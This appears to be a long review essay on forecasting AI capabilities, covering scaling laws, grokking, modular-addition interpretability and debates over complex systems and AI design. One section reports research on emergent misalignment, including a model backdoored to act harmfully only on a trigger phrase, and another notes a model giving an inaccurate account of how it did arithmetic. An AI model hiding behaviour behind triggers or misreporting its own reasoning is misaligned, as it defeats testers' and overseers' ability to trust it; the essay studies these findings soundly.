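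Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell with model size even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. They noted that this did not show at what size the scores would start to rise. They also thought that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, since these occurred on multiple-choice tests too.

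Some jumps in ability remain under a different metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that the Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. For example, if each of four options is equally often correct, a model that always gives the first a probability of 70% and the others 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, but it knows no more about the questions. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore come partly from better guessing.

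Du and colleagues propose plotting abilities against a model's loss instead of its size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they conclude that such abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point."

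The same overview describes a different objection, from Lu and colleagues. They attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, researchers can explain the abilities without assuming that models have acquired anything more. A forecaster would still need to know when in-context learning will become good enough for a given task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent overview, still treats the suddenness of these abilities as disputed.

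### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer returned to the problem with a different group, including Schoelkopf, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score, and measured at each step how closely the result tracked the computing power used in training.

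The first step takes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer among all the text that could come next. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of this probability correlated above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. The second step keeps only the probabilities of the options listed in the question and rescales them to add up to 1. This cut the proportion of questions with such a high correlation to about 40%. The last step marks the model right if its top choice is correct, which reduced the proportion further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

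To predict a model's multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the correct one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model chooses the wrong option.

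Changing the metric doesn't solve this problem. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and using it did not restore the correlation lost in the second step. The fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions either, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is a close rival to the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option in every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which is encouraging. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

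### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores no better than chance, because the scores have no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got some information out of such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models started to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models given only a few examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made this happen earlier.

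Snell and colleagues fitted a curve in which the score stays flat until the model's loss falls below a threshold T, and then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n, according to the formula T = k(log n)^a + c, where k, a and c are constants. They fine-tuned weak models with different values of n, fitted the constants to the results, and then set n to the small number of examples that a prompt would contain. The formula then predicts the loss at which models without fine-tuning will begin to beat chance.

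They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using snapshots saved during training. They fitted the formula only to the smallest model, which was at or very near chance on all four tests, and checked the predictions against the two larger ones. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in units of loss. That tolerance is fairly generous, because by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters with a trillion tokens of data lowers the loss by only about 0.1. But many of the predictions were much closer.

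How far ahead the method could predict depended on the test. On MMLU, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to beat chance. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 for a test of common sense and 2.3 for a test of grammar. Snell and colleagues contrast these figures with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which relied on small models that could already do the task occasionally.

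These tests were retrospective, since everyone already knew that the larger models would succeed. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, for APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained in the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because Meta had not made a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

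Snell and colleagues also tried a metric based on the probability of the correct answer and still found jumps on MMLU and the common-sense test. This agrees with Du and colleagues' findings and suggests that something other than all-or-nothing scoring causes at least some of the jumps.

### How often do the trends hold?

A study can easily mislead by choosing tasks that happen to scale well or badly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked how often a plot of the score against a simple transformation of the loss is a straight line, as researchers often assume. It was for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores variously got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, showed no trend, or jumped.

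The trend could also depend on choices that seem unimportant. Researchers who compare models trained on different data need to measure the loss on the same text. With one choice of text, two sets of training data looked equally good for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, one set looked much better. The same change reversed which set looked better on a test of conversational question answering.

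They also compared ten tasks shared by Gadre's study and another, and found clearly different trends for three. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, scores went up and down in Gadre's study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a reading test, the other study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

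The 39% comes from one set of tasks and one group's models, so it is not an estimate for language models in general. Better methods might also raise it. But it does mean a forecaster has to check that a particular test scales predictably before relying on the trend. Gadre and colleagues had themselves found that individual tasks were hard to predict and the average over many tasks was much easier.

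Chance also makes prediction harder. Two networks with the same size, data and hyperparameters can turn out differently because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, both of which are set by a number called the random seed. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small networks with different seeds on tasks that required them to handle longer inputs than they had trained on. The results could fall into two clusters, networks that had learned the task and networks that hadn't. As the networks grew, the proportion that had learned the task changed gradually, but someone who followed a single seed might see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump.

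For example, suppose that 30% of networks of one size learn a task, and 70% of networks of the next size up. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which would look like an emergent ability. The researcher has a 9% chance of seeing the reverse. Training several networks of each size would reveal the gradual change, but developers of the largest models can rarely afford to do that.

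### Reinforcement learning

The laws described so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, the study used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Khatri and colleagues fitted the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

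R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate every 100 training steps by having the model attempt each of 1,000 problems 16 times. The model did not train on these problems, but they came from the same source as the training problems. The curve therefore predicts how well the model will do on more problems of the same kind, not whether it will acquire a different ability.

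They found that this curve gave more stable fits than a power law. It also separates how fast a training method learns from the ceiling it reaches. One method may learn faster but reach a lower ceiling than another, so a developer who compared them only early in training could choose the wrong one.

Early results can be a poor guide to the ceiling. Suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 10%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint after 100 units of computing power, while the second has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its midpoint after 200. After 10 units, their pass rates are 13.6% and 13.8%, a difference that noise could easily hide. After 1,000 units, they are 46% and 77%. Khatri and colleagues leave out the earliest part of training when they fit the curve, but a forecaster still needs to see the curve begin to level off.

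*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly notes that the levelling-off usually comes after much more training than most researchers can afford. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. When the researchers extended them to twice as much computing power, the predictions were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tasks, but less so for coding and planning. Doubling is a short extrapolation compared with the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. The simpler law has no ceiling, so the two laws' predictions must eventually differ, and a forecaster can't tell which to use from an almost perfect fit.

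### An index and a single test in 2026

In 2026, a broad measure of progress followed its trend while results on a single test changed very fast. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024.

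ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by an AI model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got that score with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's features for managing context, so even an accurate forecast of the model's abilities would not have been enough to predict its score.

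Neither series tests scaling laws, because newer models differ from older ones in their data and training as well as their size. Developers may also have worked specifically on the skills that ARC-AGI-3 requires. But the contrast would be expected if an index averages many tests whose scores rise steeply at different times. Some scores have already reached their maximum while others have barely started to rise, so the average grows steadily.

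The jump on ARC-AGI-3 looks less abrupt when measured in log odds of success, which went from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, or roughly one unit a month throughout. However, it is easy to find a regular pattern in three points after the fact, and a score as low as March's 0.5% is hard to measure precisely. A forecaster in March had only the first point and could not tell how fast the log odds would rise.

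## Can a trained network's behaviour be worked out from its weights and data?

Anyone with access to a trained network can read its weights exactly, but the usual way to find out what it does is to run it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wrote in 2023 that they understood the arithmetic in each neuron, "but we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see."

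Running a network on one prompt shows how it answers that prompt, but not how it would answer others. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all. To say what the model does in general, someone has to find a shorter account of what its weights compute. Forecasting its behaviour from the training data is even harder, because the forecaster doesn't have the weights yet.

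### A network that memorises first

Researchers have made the most progress with very small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers return to 0 at 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

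The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on unseen ones. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had discovered and named this kind of delayed generalisation in *Grokking*. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97, a network was almost perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to do as well on unseen examples.

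Power and colleagues also trained a network on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and it failed to generalise in the time allowed even when it trained on 95% of the possible examples. An observer therefore can't tell from perfect training accuracy whether a network is about to generalise.

### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their finished network adds. It first places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs, approximately following the school formula

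cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One circle would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores, which all peak together only at the correct answer. If all five counted equally, 17, the correct answer to 60 + 70, would score 5, while 18 would score about −2.

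The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with a simple trigonometric formula raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss a lot, while removing nearly everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

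These tests are better evidence than a pattern in the weights alone, because they show that the network depends on the pattern. The five frequencies explain only one narrow ability, but they are the kind of compact internal description that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want to see before anyone calls an ability emergent.

### What changed before the jump

Grokking happens within a single training run, unlike the jumps that appear as models get bigger, so researchers can look for gradual changes underlying it. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. Excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as it starts to rely on the algorithm.

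| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Most of the algorithm therefore formed while the network's visible performance hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. The algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once it works well, weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers, and performance on unseen sums jumps. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. Weight decay can't always be necessary, though, because Power and colleagues used none in their division example.

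The two measures explained the jump but did not forecast it. The researchers learned from the finished network which five frequencies mattered, so they could not have calculated either measure during the first run. They also acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

Other researchers have studied what controls the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used a theory about the overall size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a theoretical result that networks starting with large weights switch to a different kind of solution after a time of order (1/λ) log α, where λ is the strength of weight decay and α is the scale of the starting weights. Halving a small weight decay should therefore roughly double the delay. A forecaster can use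 this result to predict how the delay will change, but not the epoch at which it will end.

### A different algorithm for the same task

Similar networks can learn to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the algorithm that Nanda's group found, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used one it calls the Pizza, which also puts the numbers on a circle but takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

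This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 3 + 9 is 12, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its hyperparameters. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, which passes information between positions in the input. Networks with weak attention usually learned the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that answered every unseen sum correctly, only 34% arranged the numbers in the nearly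 perfect circles that the researchers looked for. A person who saw only the test results could not have told these networks apart. Someone who had studied only Nanda's network would often have been wrong about how the others worked.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. In both, a network uses a few frequencies, and each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers. The correct answer is the number that best fits all the groups. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear result grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments supported this.

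For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda's network used five. The simplest networks are an exception and use all 56 available frequencies. This theory is also a coarse-graining, because it predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn but not which ones.

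### Forecasting a network before training

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reverse question of how a trained network works from the forward question of why training on the data produced that network. Nanda's group had answered the reverse question in 2023. Others took about three more years to answer much of the forward question, and only for even simpler networks.

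*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two-layer networks that learn addition modulo 23. Each unit's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, which grow at different rates during training until one dominates. For a simplified network early in training, He, Wang and colleagues proved that which frequency dominates depends on how strong each one is at the start and how closely its waves in the unit's input and output weights are aligned. Someone who read the starting weights could therefore often forecast what a unit would learn without running the training.

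Their analysis also predicts which wrong answers score highest. In an idealised network, these are 2x and 2y for the sum x + y. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer (11), 4.75 for 6 and 16, and −1 for all other numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a simplified set of equations could predict the result of training. They ran the equations and real training from the same starting weights, using addition modulo 7 and 50 units. About half the units developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of these. Only three frequencies were possible, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The equations have to be run step by step, so the predictions came from simulating a simpler system rather than from a formula that gave the result at once.

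Wang and colleagues based their other forecast only on the statistics of the training examples. The task was XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. They calculated that the weights should form patterns of pluses and minuses instead of smooth waves, and many units in the trained network did develop such patterns. But the calculation relies on the symmetry of the task, and ordinary text has no comparably simple symmetry. They also do not claim that their approximations hold throughout training.

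### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other language models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. To the researchers' surprise, the models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, they gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans, though they often answered the same questions normally.

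The team ran control experiments to find out which part of the training mattered. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the context in which the model supplied it also mattered. Models trained to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently from the insecure-code models. In a further experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its harmful answers to other questions also depended on the phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase could have concluded that the model was safe.

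Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, and they rated the real ones as very surprising. This is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because people can be surprised by a result they would have given a reasonable probability. But it suggests that most experts would not have expected the outcome just from knowing the training data.

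Within months, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offered an explanation. A team at OpenAI compared the activations inside models before and after such fine-tuning. They found a feature, a recurring pattern of activations, that was associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text and became stronger after the fine-tuning. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. So the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a general character that the model had already learned, as well as teaching it to write bad code.

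Developers can monitor this feature during training, which may give them early warning of the next case. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had already seen the harmful answers. To forecast those answers from the data, they would have needed to know that training on insecure code would strengthen this feature rather than one that only affects programming.

### Describing large models and predicting them

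Researchers can now trace some of the steps by which a large model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, when writing a rhyming couplet, it often picked out possible rhymes before starting the second line. It added two numbers along parallel paths, including one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the method it had used.

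These explanations cover individual prompts, and the methods gave a satisfying account of only a minority of the prompts researchers tried. As with learned look-ahead in chess networks, the researchers usually started from something the model had already done. They could then predict the effect of changing a feature, and they tested these predictions by experiment. These are real predictions, but they are much narrower than predicting what a model will do on prompts unlike any that people have studied.

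*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites evidence from Li and colleagues (2025) that grokking also occurs when large language models train on text. Different kinds of ability began to generalise at different times, often long after the training loss had levelled off. The paths that training examples took through the network changed from nearly random to more structured, and similar examples came to share paths. Like Nanda, Li and colleagues measured a gradual change underlying a sudden improvement, but they did so on a far larger scale and without recovering the algorithm the network had learned.

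In February 2026, He and colleagues still wrote that nobody fully understands how networks build their internal representations during training, and gave this as a reason for studying toy problems. Their forecasts of what training will produce, like those of Wang and colleagues, are for two-layer networks and a single arithmetic task. Neither paper extends these forecasts to a model that can hold a conversation.

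### Has anyone shown that the derivation is impossible?

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that networks are complex systems whose abilities emerge in the same way as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. An ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network and is spread across its weights. The neurons' arithmetic must be nonlinear, since a network whose layers were all linear could do no more than a single linear layer. He adds that networks are extremely sensitive to their starting state. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

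He concludes from this that nobody can analytically infer a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or the reverse. He compares networks to cellular automata and borrows Bedau's idea of weak emergence. He prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" for networks, because developers find out what a network can learn by training it.

Havlík is right to reject definitions of emergence that depend on a sudden jump. He points out that if developers had only ever built very large networks, they would never have seen an ability appear as networks grew, but the ability would still have arisen from interactions between neurons. Most of what a neural network can do, including addition modulo 113, is emergent under the broad definition.

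His claim about derivation is harder to defend. He says that predicting a network's abilities is "very difficult and probably impossible", and elsewhere that there is no satisfactory way to deduce its generalisation from a description of each neuron's activity, "in principle and even more so in practice". The practical difficulty is well supported, but the claim that it is impossible in principle needs a proof, which he doesn't give.

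If the claim covers all networks, a network trained on modular addition is a counterexample. Nanda's group started from its weights and activations and found an algorithm that explains why it can add pairs it has never seen. Havlík could reply that this network is too small to count as complex, but he would then have to say how large a network must be before the derivation becomes impossible, and he could no longer use grokking in small networks as evidence. Grokking is doubtful evidence of complexity anyway, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, a standard statistical method without neurons.

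Sensitivity to the starting weights doesn't establish the claim either, because abilities can be much more stable than weights. This sensitivity makes the final weights hard to forecast, just as a tiny error in x ruins a long forecast of the map 4x(1 − x). But Nanda and colleagues trained their network from five different random starts, and it grokked every time. Developers can also record the starting weights exactly, although differences in how hardware rounds numbers may still make two runs diverge.

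A shortcut may exist long before anyone finds it. Researchers have found that the starting weights largely decide which frequency a unit will settle on, at least in simple cases. In 2023, before they found this, somebody could have said that the only way to learn the frequency was to train the network. Nobody has found a similar result for language models, which is some evidence that one would be hard to find but doesn't show that none exists. For Rule 110, mathematicians have stronger evidence than the lack of a known shortcut, because they proved that prediction is P-complete.

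None of Havlík's evidence points to strong emergence. A computer can produce the model's answer from the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings alone, and it can produce the weights from the data, the starting weights and the training procedure, so the behaviour is reducible in principle. It is also weakly emergent if there is no much shorter way to derive it, which may be true of some abilities and not others. For example, a language model could do arithmetic by a compact method that people can extract, while its sense of which joke suits which audience could consist of thousands of separately learned fragments with no description shorter than the weights themselves.

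## Does unpredictability prevent us from designing an intelligent system?

Developers sell language models to millions of people, although nobody can work out from the weights how those models will behave in general. In 2005 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that this kind of difficulty in predicting a whole system's behavior from its parts would defeat most attempts to build general intelligence. He made the argument on the mailing list where Goertzel, Wilson and Yudkowsky were debating, developed it over the next two years, and later called it the complex systems problem.

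### The complex systems problem

Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, set out an argument with four steps:

1. When many simple parts adapt and interact, people usually cannot derive the behaviour of the whole from the local rules.
2. A general intelligence needs parts of this kind, because it has to learn from a real environment.
3. Designers who copy the parts' mechanisms from the behaviour they want in the whole will therefore probably not get that behaviour.
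4. For the same reason, nobody can guarantee what such a system will do, including whether it will be safe.

Loosemore based the first step on what people observe when they build such systems. He wrote that most behave chaotically and some quickly get stuck in one state. A few fall in between, at what complexity researchers call the edge of chaos, and produce orderly patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically. He thought, for instance, that no function exists that would take the rule of the Game of Life and return all its gliders, glider guns and other regular forms.

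Loosemore mainly criticized the use of Bayesian inference, a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Yudkowsky regarded it as part of the right way to measure how well a mind works. Loosemore thought that Yudkowsky and others were mistaking a description of intelligent behaviour for the mechanism that produces it. He compared them to the Ptolemaic astronomers, who could fit any planet's path by adding more circles to its orbit, even though the circles did not explain why planets move. He wrote that a system with Bayesian parts might run well for a while on knowledge its programmers had supplied, and then gradually seize up.

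Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, added that a complex system whose parts and whole both behaved in a Bayesian way would be an "utter freak". He expected most of the trouble to come from the machinery that learns new concepts and connects them to things in the world, which programmers often avoid building by supplying the concepts themselves. He challenged his opponents to show a system forming abstract concepts in fields far from its original programming.

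Loosemore thought general intelligence was possible. He wanted researchers to build many candidate systems with different local mechanisms and test which ones behave intelligently, instead of spending years on a single design that looks right on paper. He also recommended staying close to the design of the human mind, because evolution had already produced mechanisms that work there. He doubted that tuning a tidier design would make up for any missing mechanisms.

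### Do the steps hold up?

Loosemore's evidence that people usually cannot derive a system's overall behaviour came from systems that complexity researchers had chosen to study. Researchers tend to choose systems that surprise them, so their experience is a poor guide to how often such derivations are impossible. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead examined a whole family of automata and found exact large-scale descriptions for most of them, though some of these descriptions contained almost no information.

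A designer also doesn't need a formula for every pattern a system can produce. Life Without Death is hard to predict in general, yet Griffeath and Moore designed working logic circuits in it using only ladders whose collisions they had worked out.

In 2008 Loosemore proposed four warning signs that a system is beyond design: its parts remember, develop, have individual identities, and respond nonlinearly. He claimed that nobody understood any system with all four. Critics replied that engineers had been building such systems for years, and one critic gave Google's data centres as an example. These work roughly as intended, so the four signs together do not rule out design.

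The human brain and every large neural network fit the claim that general intelligence needs adaptive, interacting parts, but they don't show that nothing else would work. Loosemore said only that there were "overwhelming indications" that a complete Bayesian system would be complex, and that it would be extraordinarily interesting if it were not.

He was too confident that a whole never behaves like its parts. The cellular automaton Rule 128 is a counterexample, because its coarse-grained version is also Rule 128. Judea Pearl's work on probability in the early 1980s provides a more relevant one. If the variables in a problem are linked like the branches of a tree, parts that apply the rules of probability to messages from their neighbours will together reach the exact Bayesian answer for the whole. When the links form loops, the same evidence can reach a part more than once, and the answer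 is generally no longer exact. Somebody also has to choose the variables beforehand, so Pearl's method doesn't meet Loosemore's challenge to form new concepts.

His conclusion about guarantees does not follow from the rest of the argument, because people can sometimes prove that a system will stay within a limit without being able to predict what it will do there. In the Game of Life, for example, nothing can spread by more than one cell per generation, so changing one cell is guaranteed not to affect another cell 101 places away within 100 generations, however chaotic the activity between them.

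### Predicting only what matters

Wilson based his reply on this distinction, arguing that a designer who wants a safe system has to predict only that its goals will stay within certain bounds. He said its particular thoughts and actions can remain unpredictable, and agreed that predicting much more than the goals would be impossible. To keep the goals within bounds, he proposed restricting how components interact so that if each component had the right property, any combination of them would too.

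For example, suppose every component of a control system produces a number between 0 and 1, and components can combine their numbers only by averaging them. The system's output must then lie between 0 and 1, no matter how many components there are or how they are connected.

A system restricted to taking averages cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, which a network of three ordinary units can do. If both inputs are 1, every average of them is also 1, but the answer should be 0. Wilson admitted that his constraints had at first seemed to rule out any practical design. He later came to believe that there were acceptable substitutes for the techniques he had to give up, but he offered this only as his opinion. His theory still assumed unlimited computing power, and he was still working on a demonstration.

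Goals are also harder to bound than outputs, because nobody writes down the goals of a trained network and a designer first has to find them. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Wilson had expected such difficulties. He thought people could probably build a general intelligence through emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but that it would very likely be hostile to human goals.

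Developers relied heavily on brute force, but they can still apply a weaker version of Wilson's idea by putting limits around the network instead of inside it. For example, they can control which files and websites a model can reach. Such limits restrict what the model can do, whatever its goals are, but only if the software enforcing them has no security holes.

### What has complexity theory predicted?

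Yudkowsky, who called this field "chaos theory", asked Loosemore for one example of a technical understanding from it that helps people make better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes. Loosemore answered that chaos theory was a different subject with no relevance to AI, and explained his argument at length without giving an example. About two weeks later, Wilson wrote that nobody had yet met the challenge.

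An argument that certain predictions are impossible can be correct without making useful predictions of its own. Turing's proof about the halting problem is an example. But Turing showed exactly which problem has no general solution. Loosemore's warning was hard to act on because he could not say how much complexity is too much, or how a designer would recognise it.

The study of interacting parts produces useful predictions outside AI, such as the Sugiyama group's forecast that cars at a chosen density would form a traffic jam, but predictions about intelligence are harder to find.

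One candidate came almost twenty years after the challenge, in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate language models to predict different one-dimensional cellular automata, then compared the models on other tasks. Models trained on rules of intermediate complexity did best, as the idea of an edge of chaos would suggest. Those trained on uniform or repetitive patterns did worse, and those trained on highly chaotic patterns often did too.

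This is the kind of testable claim that Yudkowsky wanted, but it is about which data to train on. It does not show that the mechanisms inside an intelligent system must be at the edge of chaos, or that designers cannot predict what they will do. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that exposure to complexity may be enough to create intelligence, which goes far beyond their experiment.

Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, are more pessimistic, suggesting that AI systems may pass a critical point beyond which more complexity brings stagnation or instability instead of greater ability. They simulated the evolution of AI systems, using benchmark scores as a proxy for complexity, and tested several methods of detecting the critical point. One method, CUSUM, adds up deviations from an expected value until the total passes a threshold. For example, if scores that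 should rise by two points a month rise by only one, the shortfall reaches six points after six months, even though each month's shortfall might have looked like noise.

The simulations show what crossing a critical point might look like, but they are not evidence that real AI systems have one. Benchmark scores are also an awkward stand-in for complexity. They measure ability, so a study that relies on them cannot easily show that complexity kept rising after ability stopped. Susnjak and colleagues relate their results to the uneven abilities of language models, which do well on some tasks and badly on others that seem similar. But a model can be uneven without becoming unstable as it grows. Epoch AI's index was still rising at about its usual rate in September 2026, but this does not rule out a later critical point. The detection methods could still help developers who want early warning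 of a change in a trend, whatever its cause.

### Building without full understanding

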